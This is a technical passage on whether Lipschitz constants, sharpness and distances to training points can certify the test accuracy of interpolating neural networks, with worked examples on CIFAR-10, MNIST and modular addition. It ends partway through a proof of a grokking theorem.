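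For networks of realistic size, the first term is large even when k is high. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the ordinary length of an input gradient can be up to 3,072^0.45 ≈ 37 times its 20-norm. If G has its value for k = 10 and, for simplicity, C·‖W₁ᵀ‖/‖x_i‖ is assumed to be 1, the slope bound is about 37·(141 + 1) ≈ 5,300. For targets of +1 and −1, this certifies a radius of about 0.0002. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that is about a twentieth of the distance the image moves (1/255 ≈ 0.004) under the smallest change to one pixel of a standard image file.

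Adding training data shrinks δ but raises G. If the data fill an m-dimensional set, n points cover it at a spacing of roughly n^(−1/m), so δ² shrinks like n^(−2/m). With a fixed number of weights, G² grows like n^(1/k), so the first term vanishes only if m < 2k. If the number of weights grows in proportion to n, G² grows like n^(2/k), so m must be less than k. Ma and Ying state the stricter condition, m < k, although their formula requires it only when the number of weights grows with n. It's still the safer condition, since fitting larger datasets exactly generally requires larger networks. In both cases, the remaining constants must stay bounded and ε₂ must go to zero.

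Other proofs also show that flatness helps much less in high dimensions. Liang and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks on data spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball, without assuming that the network fits the data exactly. They prove that stable minima do generalize, but that in the worst case, for n training points, the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). In ten dimensions, halving the gap can therefore take 45 times as much data. This is because a unit that few training points activate adds little to the curvature of the loss, however large its weights are. In one experiment, they trained a network on 512 noisy samples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a high learning rate, each unit was active on at most 10% of the data but kept large weights, and the mean squared error was about 1.1. With a low learning rate and a penalty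 on the size of the weights, the error was 0.055.

### Rescaling the layers

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected to any explanation of generalization that relies on flatness. ReLU satisfies max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z) for every positive α, so multiplying the first-layer weights of a two-layer ReLU network by α and dividing the second-layer weights by α leaves every output unchanged. But this rescaling changes the derivatives with respect to the weights, and can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, scaling each layer by a positive factor leaves the function unchanged if the product of the factors is 1 (*Rényi Sharpness*, 2025).

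Rescaling the layers without changing the network's function does not affect the inequality between the input gradient and the first-layer gradient. When W₁ becomes αW₁, a given change in W₁ has 1/α times its former effect on the output, so ∇_{W₁}f shrinks by the factor α. The product ‖W₁‖·‖∇_{W₁}f‖ therefore stays the same, and so does the input gradient. The bound stops being invariant when sharpness, which includes the gradients of all the other layers, replaces the first-layer gradient.

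The two-weight network f(x) = v·max(0, ux), with one training point at x = 1 and target 1, illustrates this. At that point, the derivative of f is v with respect to u and u with respect to v, so the sharpness is u² + v². The table starts from u = v = 1 and rescales the weights without changing the function, so the function's squared slope in x at the training point is 1 in every row.

| α | u and v | Sharpness | First-layer norm² × first-layer gradient² | First-layer norm² × sharpness | Total weight norm² × sharpness |
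|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 and 10 | 100.01 | 1 | 1.0001 | 10,002 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 and 0.1 | 100.01 | 1 | 10,001 | 10,002 |

All three products are valid upper bounds on the squared slope, but the last two depend on how the weights are split between the layers. Using the norm of all the weights, as Tan and Huang do in their theorem on delayed generalization, makes the bound looser still. Rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit but can't lower it below 2 here, so a network can have high sharpness and a gentle slope. Ma and Ying accept this and suggest that flatness may be sufficient for generalization but isn't necessary. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) finds the same asymmetry in networks without activation functions. It measures sharpness by the largest eigenvalue, which has a positive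 minimum but becomes arbitrarily high if one weight matrix has a small enough norm.

Ma and Ying reply that SGD doesn't reach such lopsided solutions. During training, the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers hardly changes, and in the limit of a very small learning rate it doesn't change at all. In the example, u² − v² starts at 0 and would have to reach 99.99 for the solution in the last row. The reply is plausible, but it is exact only for tiny learning rates, whereas the stability argument needs a learning rate large enough to exclude sharp minima. Ma and Ying therefore measured the first-layer norm while training a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The norm rose from 1.03 to 2.01 after 10,000 steps, 2.26 after 20,000 and 2.27 by 50,000, so the factor ‖W₁‖² in the bound grew almost fivefold before levelling off.

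### Measurements on trained networks

In small experiments in 2021, Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on 5,000 images from five FashionMNIST classes and a convolutional network on 2,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. For several learning rates and batch sizes, they compared the root-mean-square weight gradient, which is the square root of the sharpness, with the root-mean-square input gradient. Their scatter plots show a strong correlation, and both gradients were smaller at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes. A 14-layer network trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 gave similar results.

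Chen and colleagues point out that the inequality does not explain this correlation by itself, because its factor ‖W₁‖²/min‖x_i‖² also varies between networks. They trained 100 networks for each of three combinations of architecture and dataset. Sharpness correlated positively with the average input slope at the training points in all three, but the upper bound did not always. For fully connected networks on FashionMNIST, the bound that uses the sharpness of all the weights correlated negatively with the slope, while the version that uses only the first-layer gradient correlated positively. Going from the first-layer gradient to all the weights also made the bound much looser and removed its invariance to rescaling.

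The scale of the weights matters even more when the networks differ in design. Chen and colleagues also examined 181 pretrained vision transformers (networks that apply attention layers to images) and found no correlation between raw sharpness and raw slope. A positive trend appeared when they multiplied each weight's contribution to sharpness by the square of that weight, which removes the effect of rescaling, and multiplied the slope by the size of the input. Two model families, MobileViT and FastViT, did not follow the trend.

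The link between flatness and accuracy is less clear. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, sharpness was more closely related to the input slope than to the gap between training and test performance, and lower sharpness did not always mean higher test accuracy. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) found, mostly for transformers, that even measures designed to be invariant to rescaling do not correlate well with generalization. In several cases, sharper minima had lower errors on data unlike the training data. By contrast, *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports a systematic correlation between generalization and an invariant measure designed for convolutional networks. *Rényi Sharpness* notes that invariant measures can differ in how closely they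 track generalization, so results for one need not carry over to another.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows for a measure based on the last layer that a guarantee derived from flatness can also fail if it ignores the gradients of individual examples. At a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, but the individual gradients may be nonzero and cancel out. A certificate that ignored them underestimated an increase in the loss by a factor of more than 210. Ma and Ying's derivation avoids this error because an exact fit under squared-error loss makes every example's loss gradient zero.

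Their bound still applies only around training points, and the input slope can behave differently at test points. Chen and colleagues computed the same quantities on held-out images while a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. On those images, both the sharpness and the input slope rose during training, and the sharpness was even higher on the ones the network misclassified.

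## How close test points are to training points

Training can enlarge the certified radius, but it doesn't change how far test points are from training points. Those distances depend on the number of training examples and how widely the data are spread.

### Covering conditions

The covering radius h is the largest distance from any point in the input domain to its nearest training point. If h is smaller than the certified radius, every possible input has a training point close enough for the argument to apply. Ma and Ying's theorem assumes a weaker condition, that all but a share ε of test points lie within a distance δ of a training point. If δ is smaller than the certified radius and the nearby training points have the right labels, test accuracy is at least 1 − ε.

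In the earlier example in the plane, the four training points are the corners of a square with sides of length 3. The centre is the point in the square farthest from its nearest training point, so h is about 2.12. The gentler network's certified radius of 1.5 is smaller than h, but quarter-circles of that radius around the corners still cover 79% of the square, so ε would be 21% for test points drawn uniformly from the square.

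### Choosing the smoothest function that fits

For real-valued targets, de Oliveira and colleagues bound the error at a test point by (L + L_g) times its distance to the nearest training point, plus noise and fitting error. L and L_g are the Lipschitz constants of the network and the true function. Replacing the distance with h, the largest such distance in the domain, extends the bound to the whole domain, but the bound can still be too large to be useful if L is not limited.

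They remove L by choosing, among all functions that fit every training example to within a tolerance τ, one with the smallest Lipschitz constant. Suppose the noise never exceeds τ. The true function then misses no training target by more than τ, so it is one of the candidates. The chosen function can't have a larger constant than any candidate, so L ≤ L_g, and everywhere on the domain

error ≤ 2·(L_g·h + τ).

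A neural network may be unable to reach the minimum exactly, but networks with smooth activation functions can come within any ρ > 0 of it, which adds ρ·h to the bound. Ordinary training doesn't search for such a network, so the theorem doesn't cover most networks in use. The bound also still depends on L_g, and noise-free training data give only a lower limit on it, the steepest slope between any two examples.

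De Oliveira and colleagues tried the method on a system of three equations with three inputs, using 527 training points. An ordinary network fitted these points almost perfectly but had a sampled slope of 76, and its largest error on 10,000 test points was 2.95. A network trained to minimize a built-in upper bound on its Lipschitz constant reached a bound of 5.37, close to the true function's constant of about 5.28, and its largest error was 0.34. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the ordinary network's largest error to 0.36, but it gave no certified bound and worsened the fit to the training data.

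Even in three dimensions, the theorem's error bound is much larger than the smooth network's measured error. The domain has a volume of 320, so 527 balls can cover it only if their radius h is at least 0.525. The bound 2·L_g·h is therefore at least 5.5, which is 16 times the largest error measured.

### How distance shrinks with more data

De Oliveira and colleagues prove that if N training points are drawn uniformly at random from the n-dimensional unit cube, and N is large enough, the covering radius is very likely to be at most a constant times (log N/N)^(1/n). Apart from the tolerance term, the error bound shrinks at the same rate.

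The exponent 1/n comes from volume. A ball of radius r has volume proportional to rⁿ, so N balls can cover the cube only if rⁿ is at least about 1/N, up to a constant factor. The logarithm comes from random placement, because if we divide the cube into M equal cells, it takes about M·log M random points to hit every cell. The table gives (log N/N)^(1/n).

| Training points N | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 28 | n = 3,072 |
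|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.998 |
| 50,000 | 0.015 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.997 |
| 1 million | 0.0037 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.996 |
| 1 billion | 0.00014 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.994 |

Only the changes down each column are meaningful, because the theorem multiplies these values by an unspecified constant that depends on the dimension n. Going from 1,000 points to a billion shrinks the value almost 600-fold in two dimensions, but by only 0.4% in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Two random points in the 3,072-dimensional unit cube are typically about 23 apart.

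Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, calculate how many training examples are enough to meet the weaker covering condition. They measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate and assume that some classifier is correct and robust out to a distance δ at every data point, so points with different labels must be at least 2δ apart. If the number of training examples N is at least 37·⌈1/δ⌉ⁿ, where n is the number of input coordinates and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, the 1-NN rule has an average accuracy of at least 99% on new points, even after perturbations of up to δ/2.

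The proof divides the unit cube into ⌈1/δ⌉ⁿ boxes with sides of length δ. A test point that shares a box with a training point is at most δ away from it, so the two have the same label. A perturbation of less than δ/2 keeps that training point within 3δ/2, while every training point of another class stays at least 3δ/2 away. The rule can therefore fail only if the test point lands in a box without training points. If a random data point lands in a given box with probability p, the chance that the test point lands there and none of the N training points do is p·(1 − p)^N, which is at most 1/(eN). Adding this bound over all the boxes gives less than 1% when N is 37 times the number of boxes.

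The theorem holds for any data distribution, and the number of examples it requires has no logarithmic factor because 1% of test points may have no training point nearby. With δ = 0.1, it requires 3,700 examples in two dimensions and 370 billion in ten. Using Euclidean distance can require far more. Prach and Lampert also prove that robust learning takes exponentially many examples for some kinds of data.

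Boxes in which data points never fall add nothing to the sum. If images occupy only a low-dimensional part of the cube, the number of boxes that contribute grows with that lower dimension instead of with the number of pixels.

### Nearest-training distances in image datasets

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to describe how it varies locally. Prach and Lampert estimated it for CIFAR-10 from the distances between images. They assumed that the chance of a random image lying within distance r of another is proportional to r raised to the power n\*, the intrinsic dimension, and they measured n\* to be about 28. Under this assumption, the median distance from a test image to its nearest training image is roughly proportional to N^(−1/n\*), where N is the number of training images.

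Halving the typical distance therefore takes 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as much data. CIFAR-10 would need 13 trillion training images instead of 50,000. Doubling the dataset brings the nearest neighbour only 2.4% closer. Prach and Lampert calculate that reducing the typical distance to about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. By the same power law, the distance with 50,000 images is roughly 9. An interpolating network can certify a radius of 9 only if its Lipschitz constant is below 0.08.

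Other estimates differ, but most lead to similarly impractical numbers. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2019) also measured how nearest-neighbour distances shrink as a dataset grows. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) instead fitted a statistical model to the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours, and its estimate depended on whether it used 3 neighbours or up to 20. MNIST, in the table, is a set of handwritten digits.

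| Dataset | Source | Intrinsic dimension | Data needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images* | 7–13 | 128 to 8,192 times |
| MNIST | Spigler and colleagues | 15 | 33,000 times |
| CIFAR-10 | *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images* | 13–26 | 8,192 to 67 million times |
| CIFAR-10 | Prach and Lampert | 28 | 270 million times |
| CIFAR-10 | Spigler and colleagues | 35 | 34 billion times |
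| ImageNet | *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images* | 26–43 | 67 million to 8.8 trillion times |

The true dimensions may be higher, because distance-based estimates tend to be too low when the dimension is high, as Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) explain in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*. They also generated data of dimension 70 whose examples varied in overall size, much as photographs vary in contrast. An established estimator that uses both distances and angles estimated the dimension as 22.8 with the variation in size and 71.9 after they removed it. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites MNIST estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, from a newer method based on image-generating networks.

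The Lipschitz argument depends on how fast the distance from a test point to its nearest training point shrinks as the training set grows. Prach and Lampert measured this directly, as did Spigler and colleagues, but only at the sizes of existing datasets. If the data's true dimension is higher than estimated, the distance will shrink even more slowly beyond those sizes, and the figure of 10³¹ images is optimistic.

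Learning is much faster in practice than these distances would suggest. Spigler and colleagues used kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with all the training examples, to sort CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes. The error fell roughly as N^(−0.1), so halving it took about 1,000 times as much data. If we know only that the true function has a finite Lipschitz constant, the best guaranteed exponent is 1/n, or 0.03 for n = 35. Halving the error could then take 34 billion times as much data. They attribute the faster learning to the true function being smoother than a Lipschitz bound requires, which makes it easier to interpolate between distant points. In their model, an exponent of 0.1 in 35 dimensions requires a function with only about two derivatives.

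Close training points seem to help in practice. Prach and Lampert found that networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 did better on test images that had a training image nearby, at least when distance was measured by angle. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set also added about five percentage points to the share of test images that such networks classified correctly with a certified radius of 36/255.

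### Distance in learned features

Pixel distance may be the wrong measure. Shifting a photograph slightly can move it far in pixel space without changing what it shows, while a trained network may compute almost the same features (the values in a late hidden layer) for both versions. *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs* (2021) compressed the features of a ResNet18 into two numbers per image. The 1-NN rule on these two numbers classified 94.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.5% for the unmodified network. In two dimensions, halving the distance from test points to their nearest training points takes only four times as much data.

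The proof carries over to features. Write the network as f(x) = q(φ(x)), where φ computes the features and q turns them into scores. If q has the Lipschitz constant L_q, then

‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖ ≤ L_q · ‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖,

so a training point with margin m has a certified radius of m/(√2·L_q) in feature space. When q is a single matrix, as it often is, L_q is at most its spectral norm, which is easy to compute. The slope of φ no longer matters, but neither does robustness to input changes. φ could be so steep that an invisible change to an image moves its features right out of the certified ball. To say anything about input changes, we'd have to bound the slope of φ as well, which brings back the old problem of pixel distances.

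Closeness in feature space is also weaker evidence than closeness in pixel space, because training pulls together the features of images with the same label, while pixel distances don't depend on the labels. In the extreme case, the features are the network's outputs, and L_q = 1. All the training images of a class then sit at the same one-hot vector, and any test image with a confident prediction lies close to one of these vectors. The premise that the neighbour has the right label then means that the prediction is right, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. A network that has fitted random labels can meet the closeness condition in the same way.

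Hidden features are less extreme, but the same labels shaped them. The 94.4% accuracy was measured on labelled test images and could not have been derived from the distances alone. Features learned from separate data would avoid the circularity, because the training points' labels would not have influenced the distances.

Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks make more mistakes where training data are sparse in feature space. For any given image, each ReLU unit in the last such layer is either on or off, and the distance between two images is the number of units in which their patterns differ. The density P of a pattern is a count of the training images that gives more weight to closer ones, scaled so that the densities of all possible patterns add up to 1. With probability at least 1 −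 α, the expected error around a pattern, smoothed over neighbouring patterns, exceeds the smoothed training error by at most

(1/P) · √(log(2/α)/(2N)).

This bound is nearly always useless as a limit on the error rate. With 50,000 training images and α = 0.05, the expression equals 0.006/P. Since the densities P add up to 1, the expression can be below 1 for at most 164 patterns, while a layer of 512 units has 2⁵¹² possible patterns. Ji and colleagues call the bound loose and use it only to rank test images by reliability, after tuning the weights on labelled validation images.

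For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a misclassified test image ranked as less reliable than a correctly classified one in 91% and 89% of pairs. Ranking the images with a separate model of their density gave only 52% and 58%, where chance is 50%. On CIFAR-100, discarding the images with the highest bounds raised accuracy from 70–73% to 90–92%, averaged over different cut-offs.

However, the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities, a simple measure of uncertainty, detected mistakes on CIFAR-10 just as well, with 91% and 89%. Entropy doesn't use distances to training images, so density in feature space may mostly reflect the network's confidence. Ji and colleagues suggest that networks generalize better when more test inputs land in dense regions, but they describe this as an intuition rather than a formal result.

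## Whether the nearby training point has the right label

When a test point is close to a training point and the network's Lipschitz constant is small, the argument proves only that the network gives the test point the training point's label. Whether that label is right depends on the data. Suppose that 70% of test points lie inside certified balls, including 5% whose ball is centred on a training point with a different label from theirs. The network then gets 65% of test points right and 5% wrong. The argument doesn't cover the other 30%, so test accuracy is between 65% and 95%. A smaller Lipschitz constant enlarges the balls, which can raise the share of test points proved wrong as well as the share proved right.

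Wang and colleagues treat the two conditions separately in their analysis of the 1-NN rule. They describe the rule as robust when oppositely labelled points are far apart and test points lie close to training data. The distance between oppositely labelled points also limits the certified radius.

### Two ceilings

As in the earlier example in the plane, an interpolating network's output must change by √2 between two training points with different labels. If the closest such pair is s apart, L is at least √2/s, so the certified radius, 1/(√2·L), is at most s/2. No architecture or training method can raise this limit, because it depends only on the training data. The limit also holds when we measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, because larger balls around the two points would both contain their midpoint.

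Some function always reaches the ceiling, because a function with L = √2/s can fit the one-hot targets exactly. By Kirszbraun's theorem, any Lipschitz map from a set of points in one Euclidean space to another extends to the whole space with the same Lipschitz constant.

The other ceiling is the accuracy of the 1-NN rule, because the network and the rule make the same prediction inside every certified ball, as the first section showed.

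With two classes, a fit with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant can make the same predictions as the 1-NN rule. Suppose the targets are +1 and −1, and let s be the smallest distance between training points with opposite labels. Let a and b be the distances from an input to the nearest positive and the nearest negative training point. The function (b − a)/s, cut off at +1 and −1, fits every target exactly. Its Lipschitz constant is 2/s, the minimum for such labels, and it is positive exactly where the nearest training point is positive. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) obtains the same equivalence from a general family of Lipschitz extensions, and *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) extends the approach to many classes. Other functions with the same constant may be far more accurate, but a guarantee that uses only the constant and the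 exact fit must also hold for the one that matches the 1-NN rule.

That rule is quite robust. Hagai and Weiss (2024) prove in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* that the rule keeps its prediction within s/2 of every training point. If a test point's nearest training point with the right label is at distance a and its nearest one with a wrong label is at distance b, the rule keeps its correct prediction within (b − a)/2 of the test point. On 135 two-class image problems, the rule had higher average accuracy under varied attacks than networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

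The two ceilings differ when labels are noisy. Suppose there are two classes and a random 5% of labels are wrong. As the training set grows, examples with opposite labels end up arbitrarily close together, so s and the certified radius shrink to zero. The accuracy of the 1-NN rule, however, tends to 1 − 2·0.05·0.95 = 90.5% on equally noisy test labels. Wang and colleagues prove that the rule's robustness also vanishes wherever labels are uncertain, and propose deleting training points until the remaining ones with opposite labels are far apart. The Lipschitz argument would then apply to a network that fits the remaining points.

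### What local slopes change

With a global constant, the closest pair of differently labelled training points sets the radius for the whole dataset, but a local constant removes this dependence. Suppose the input is one number, with a red training point at 0, a blue one at 1 and the true boundary at 0.8. A network's red score is 1 up to 0.7, falls linearly to 0 at 0.9 and stays there, and its blue score is 1 minus the red score. The global constant is 5√2 ≈ 7.07, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. But the slope is zero everywhere within 0.7 of the red point, so the local constant certifies a radius of 0.7, which is more than s/2 = 0.5.

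The guarantee also certifies a test point at 0.6 as red. The 1-NN rule gets this point wrong because the blue training point is closer. The guarantee gets it right because it uses the location of the trained network's boundary.

Even local guarantees are limited, because balls around two differently labelled points can't overlap. Their radii can sum to at most the distance between the points, so the blue point's radius in this example is at most 0.3.

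Unequal margins can have a similar effect without local slopes. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) constructs a network with one hidden unit per training point. Its score for each class is minus the distance to the nearest training point of that class, where distance means the largest change in any coordinate. The global Lipschitz constant is 1, and the margin at a training point equals s_i, its distance to the nearest training point with another label. The certified radius is therefore s_i/2, which is larger than s/2 at most points. This avoids the first ceiling, but the second still applies because the network predicts exactly what the 1-NN rule predicts.

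### Distances between classes in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart differently labelled images are in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet photographs, grouped into nine classes). They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

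They first had to set aside a few images. One SVHN image appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another was clearly mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet contained three duplicated images labelled both cat and dog, as well as two very noisy images. With the duplicates included, s would be zero and no network could interpolate the data, because no function can give the same image two different labels. Removing three of SVHN's 73,257 training images raised s to 0.094.

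| Dataset | Closest training pair with different labels (s) | Ceiling on the radius (s/2) | Closest test and training images with different labels | Average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with another label | The same average with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.990 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
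| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.274 | 0.271 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.492 | 0.483 |

In all four datasets, every test image within s/2 of a training image has the same label as that image. The assumption that the labels match therefore holds inside every certified ball, at least for a global Lipschitz constant and this distance measure.

Yang and colleagues also prove that if any two possible inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on every possible input and robust to any change smaller than r. For each class, this classifier divides the distance from the input to the nearest member of the class by r, and it predicts the class with the smallest result. At an input of class y, the value for y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so y keeps the smallest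 value. Béthune and colleagues similarly prove that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can classify separated classes without error.

Both results establish only that a good classifier exists. Yang and colleagues' function measures an input's distance to the whole class, including members that nobody has collected, so building it requires knowing the label of every possible input. The same construction applied to only a training set gives the 1-NN rule. To check that ordinary architectures could represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained networks on the training and test images together and reached at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

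Training without the test images worked much less well. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 93.8% with ordinary training and 84.5% with the strongest setting of TRADES. That setting cut the average local slope around test images from 426 to 13 and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 48.6%.

### Separated classes can still be spread out

Classes can be far apart without the members of each class being close together. The random-label experiment in the table shows this for real images. With ten classes and random labels, about 90% of training images have a different label from a given test image, so the average distance to the nearest of them is almost the same as the average distance to the nearest training image of any class. For CIFAR-10 the random-label distance is about 0.475, while the nearest image that really belongs to another class is 0.479 away on average. A test image is therefore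 hardly closer, on average, to its own class than to the others.

The nearest training image is also usually too far away for a certified ball to reach. In the four datasets, its typical distance from a test image is roughly 2.5 to 6 times the largest possible radius. In SVHN, the largest possible radius is 0.047, and no test image was closer than 0.102 to a training image with a different random label. This minimum leaves out pairs whose random labels match, but if three test images had been within 0.047 of a training image, the chance of missing all three for that reason is about one in a thousand. So with distance measured this way and a global Lipschitz constant, the guaranteed accuracy on SVHN is practically zero for every interpolating network. In CIFAR-10, the corresponding minimum distance is 0.098, just below the largest possible radius of 0.106, so very few test images can be inside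 a ball.

The ceiling on the certified radius is less severe in Euclidean distance. One pair of training images with different labels differs by at most 0.212 in each of 3,072 values, so the two images are at most √3,072·0.212 ≈ 11.8 apart. The certified radius is therefore at most 5.9, but Prach and Lampert's fitted power law puts the median test image roughly 9 away from its nearest training image. If that estimate is right, no guarantee from a global Lipschitz constant covers even half of the CIFAR-10 test set.

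Prach and Lampert also construct an artificial dataset in which the classes are far apart and easy to distinguish, but no two examples are close. All but one of an input's coordinates are +1 or −1 at random. A fixed but arbitrary rule assigns the label +1 or −1 to each combination of these values, and the last coordinate is the label times a small number δ. The sign of the last coordinate always matches the label, so a linear function can fit the training data exactly and reach 100% test accuracy.

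Any two different inputs are nevertheless at least 2 apart, whether or not their labels match. Once the training set contains two inputs that differ in only one of the random coordinates and have different labels, the certified radius is at most about 1. A test point is then inside a ball only if it repeats a training input. The construction uses at least 64 combinations per training example, so at most 1.6% of test points repeat one, and the guaranteed accuracy is also at most 1.6%. A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists here too, but Prach and Lampert prove that no learning method can find it reliably. If an adversary may move each input by δ, accuracy averaged over all possible labelling rules is below 51%.

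### 1-NN accuracy in pixel space

On MNIST, the 1-NN rule with Euclidean pixel distance gets 3.09% of test images wrong, an older result that *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) confirms. A global constant can therefore guarantee at most 96.9% accuracy on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, *Cs231n Intro To Image Classification*, a copy of lecture notes from a Stanford course, gives a nearest-neighbour accuracy of about 40%. The ordinarily trained networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments reached 99.2% and 99.5% on MNIST and 93.8% on CIFAR-10. So for more than half of all CIFAR-10 test images, a network classifies the image correctly but this kind of guarantee can never cover it.

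The lecture notes attribute the low figure to pixel distances, which depend more on backgrounds and colours than on what an image shows. *MNIST Dataset Classification Utilizing k-NN Classifier with Modified Sliding-window Metric* (2018) points out the same problem with handwriting, where two versions of one digit can be farther apart than two different digits.

A better distance raises the highest accuracy the argument could guarantee. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* reports that allowing shifts of one pixel lowers the nearest-neighbour error on MNIST to 2.3%, and that a more elaborate distance, which allows pixels to shift independently, lowers it to 0.52%. But the network's slope must then be bounded in the new distance. If an image and its shifted copy are at distance zero, a finite Lipschitz constant requires the network to return the same scores for both, which few networks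 do.

The share of test points on which the network and the 1-NN rule agree is also an upper limit on the share that certified balls reach, since the two agree wherever a ball reaches. Yadav and Chaudhuri measured this agreement in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021), using 1,000 test images per dataset and the angle between activations as the distance. For a CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 32.8% after the first layer to 88.1% at the last, where the training labels have already shaped the distances. For an MNIST network, it rose from 96.2% to 99.8%.

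### Addition modulo 113

In some tasks, such as addition modulo 113, the nearest training point always has the wrong label. This task is a standard problem in research on delayed generalization. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, so the input has 226 coordinates, two of which are 1. The 113² = 12,769 possible pairs are split between training and testing.

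Changing one of the two numbers moves a single 1 to a new position, which moves the input by √2. This change always gives a different answer, because a + b and a + c have the same remainder only if b = c. Changing both numbers moves the input by 2. Each pair therefore has 224 others at distance √2, none with the same answer, and 12,544 at distance 2, of which only 112 have the same answer.

Any training set of more than 113 pairs contains two with the same first number, so s = √2 and the certified radius is at most √2/2 ≈ 0.71. Every test pair is at least √2 from every training pair, so no test pair lies inside a certified ball. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore zero for every interpolating network, including one that adds perfectly.

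The 1-NN ceiling is no better. If a random 30% of the pairs are in the training set, a test pair has on average 67 training pairs at distance √2, and all of them have a different answer from the test pair. The 1-NN rule therefore gets essentially every test pair wrong, whereas random guessing gets 0.9% right.

A local Lipschitz constant for a ball around a training pair does not help either. The ball would need a radius of at least 2 to reach a test pair with the same answer, and it would then contain all the pairs at distance √2, where a network that adds correctly gives other answers. A bound along the straight segment between the two pairs could still work in principle, but only if the slope there averages less than 0.707/2 ≈ 0.35. The exact fit forces a slope of at least 1 somewhere between neighbouring training pairs, so the network would have to be much flatter in the directions that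 connect equal sums.

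## A theorem that applies the argument to delayed generalization

Grokking is a rise in a network's test accuracy long after its training accuracy has reached 100%. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) gives a typical example in which the network fits its training data within about 1,000 passes, but its test accuracy stays low until about pass 4,000 and then climbs to its final level by pass 8,000.

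Training loss is close to zero throughout the plateau, so the late rise in test accuracy must come from a change in the function away from the training points. The function's slope is a natural candidate. If the slope shrinks while the network keeps fitting the training data, the certified balls grow and cover more test points. Tan and Huang turned this idea into a theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

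Take an interpolating network f with weights W, trained on n examples with squared-error loss. Let ‖W‖ be the square root of the sum of all its squared weights, S its sharpness, and β a gradient-Lipschitz constant. Define

g = √(n·‖W‖²·S / min‖x_i‖²) and r = min{1, 1/(2·(g + β))}.

By the theorem, if at least a share q of the test points have a training point within distance r, then test accuracy is at least q.

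The proof takes a test point x and a training point x_i with label y_i, at a distance d of at most r:

1. **Interpolation.** The output at x_i is exactly the one-hot vector for y_i. It is therefore enough to show that the output at x differs from it by at most ½.
2. **Mean value.** Between x_i and x, the output changes by at most d·‖J(x̂)‖, where J is the input Jacobian and x̂ is some point on the segment between them.
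3. **Change of gradient.** Since x̂ is at most d from x_i, ‖J(x̂)‖ is at most ‖J(x_i)‖ + β·d. The radius r never exceeds 1, so d ≤ 1 and β can replace β·d.
4. **Weight norm and sharpness.** By the inequality adapted from Ma and Ying, the average squared slope at the training points is at most ‖W‖²·S/min‖x_i‖². No single squared slope can exceed the sum of all n, so ‖J(x_i)‖ ≤ g.
5. **Threshold.** The output changes by at most d·(g + β), which is at most ½, so the network predicts y_i at x.

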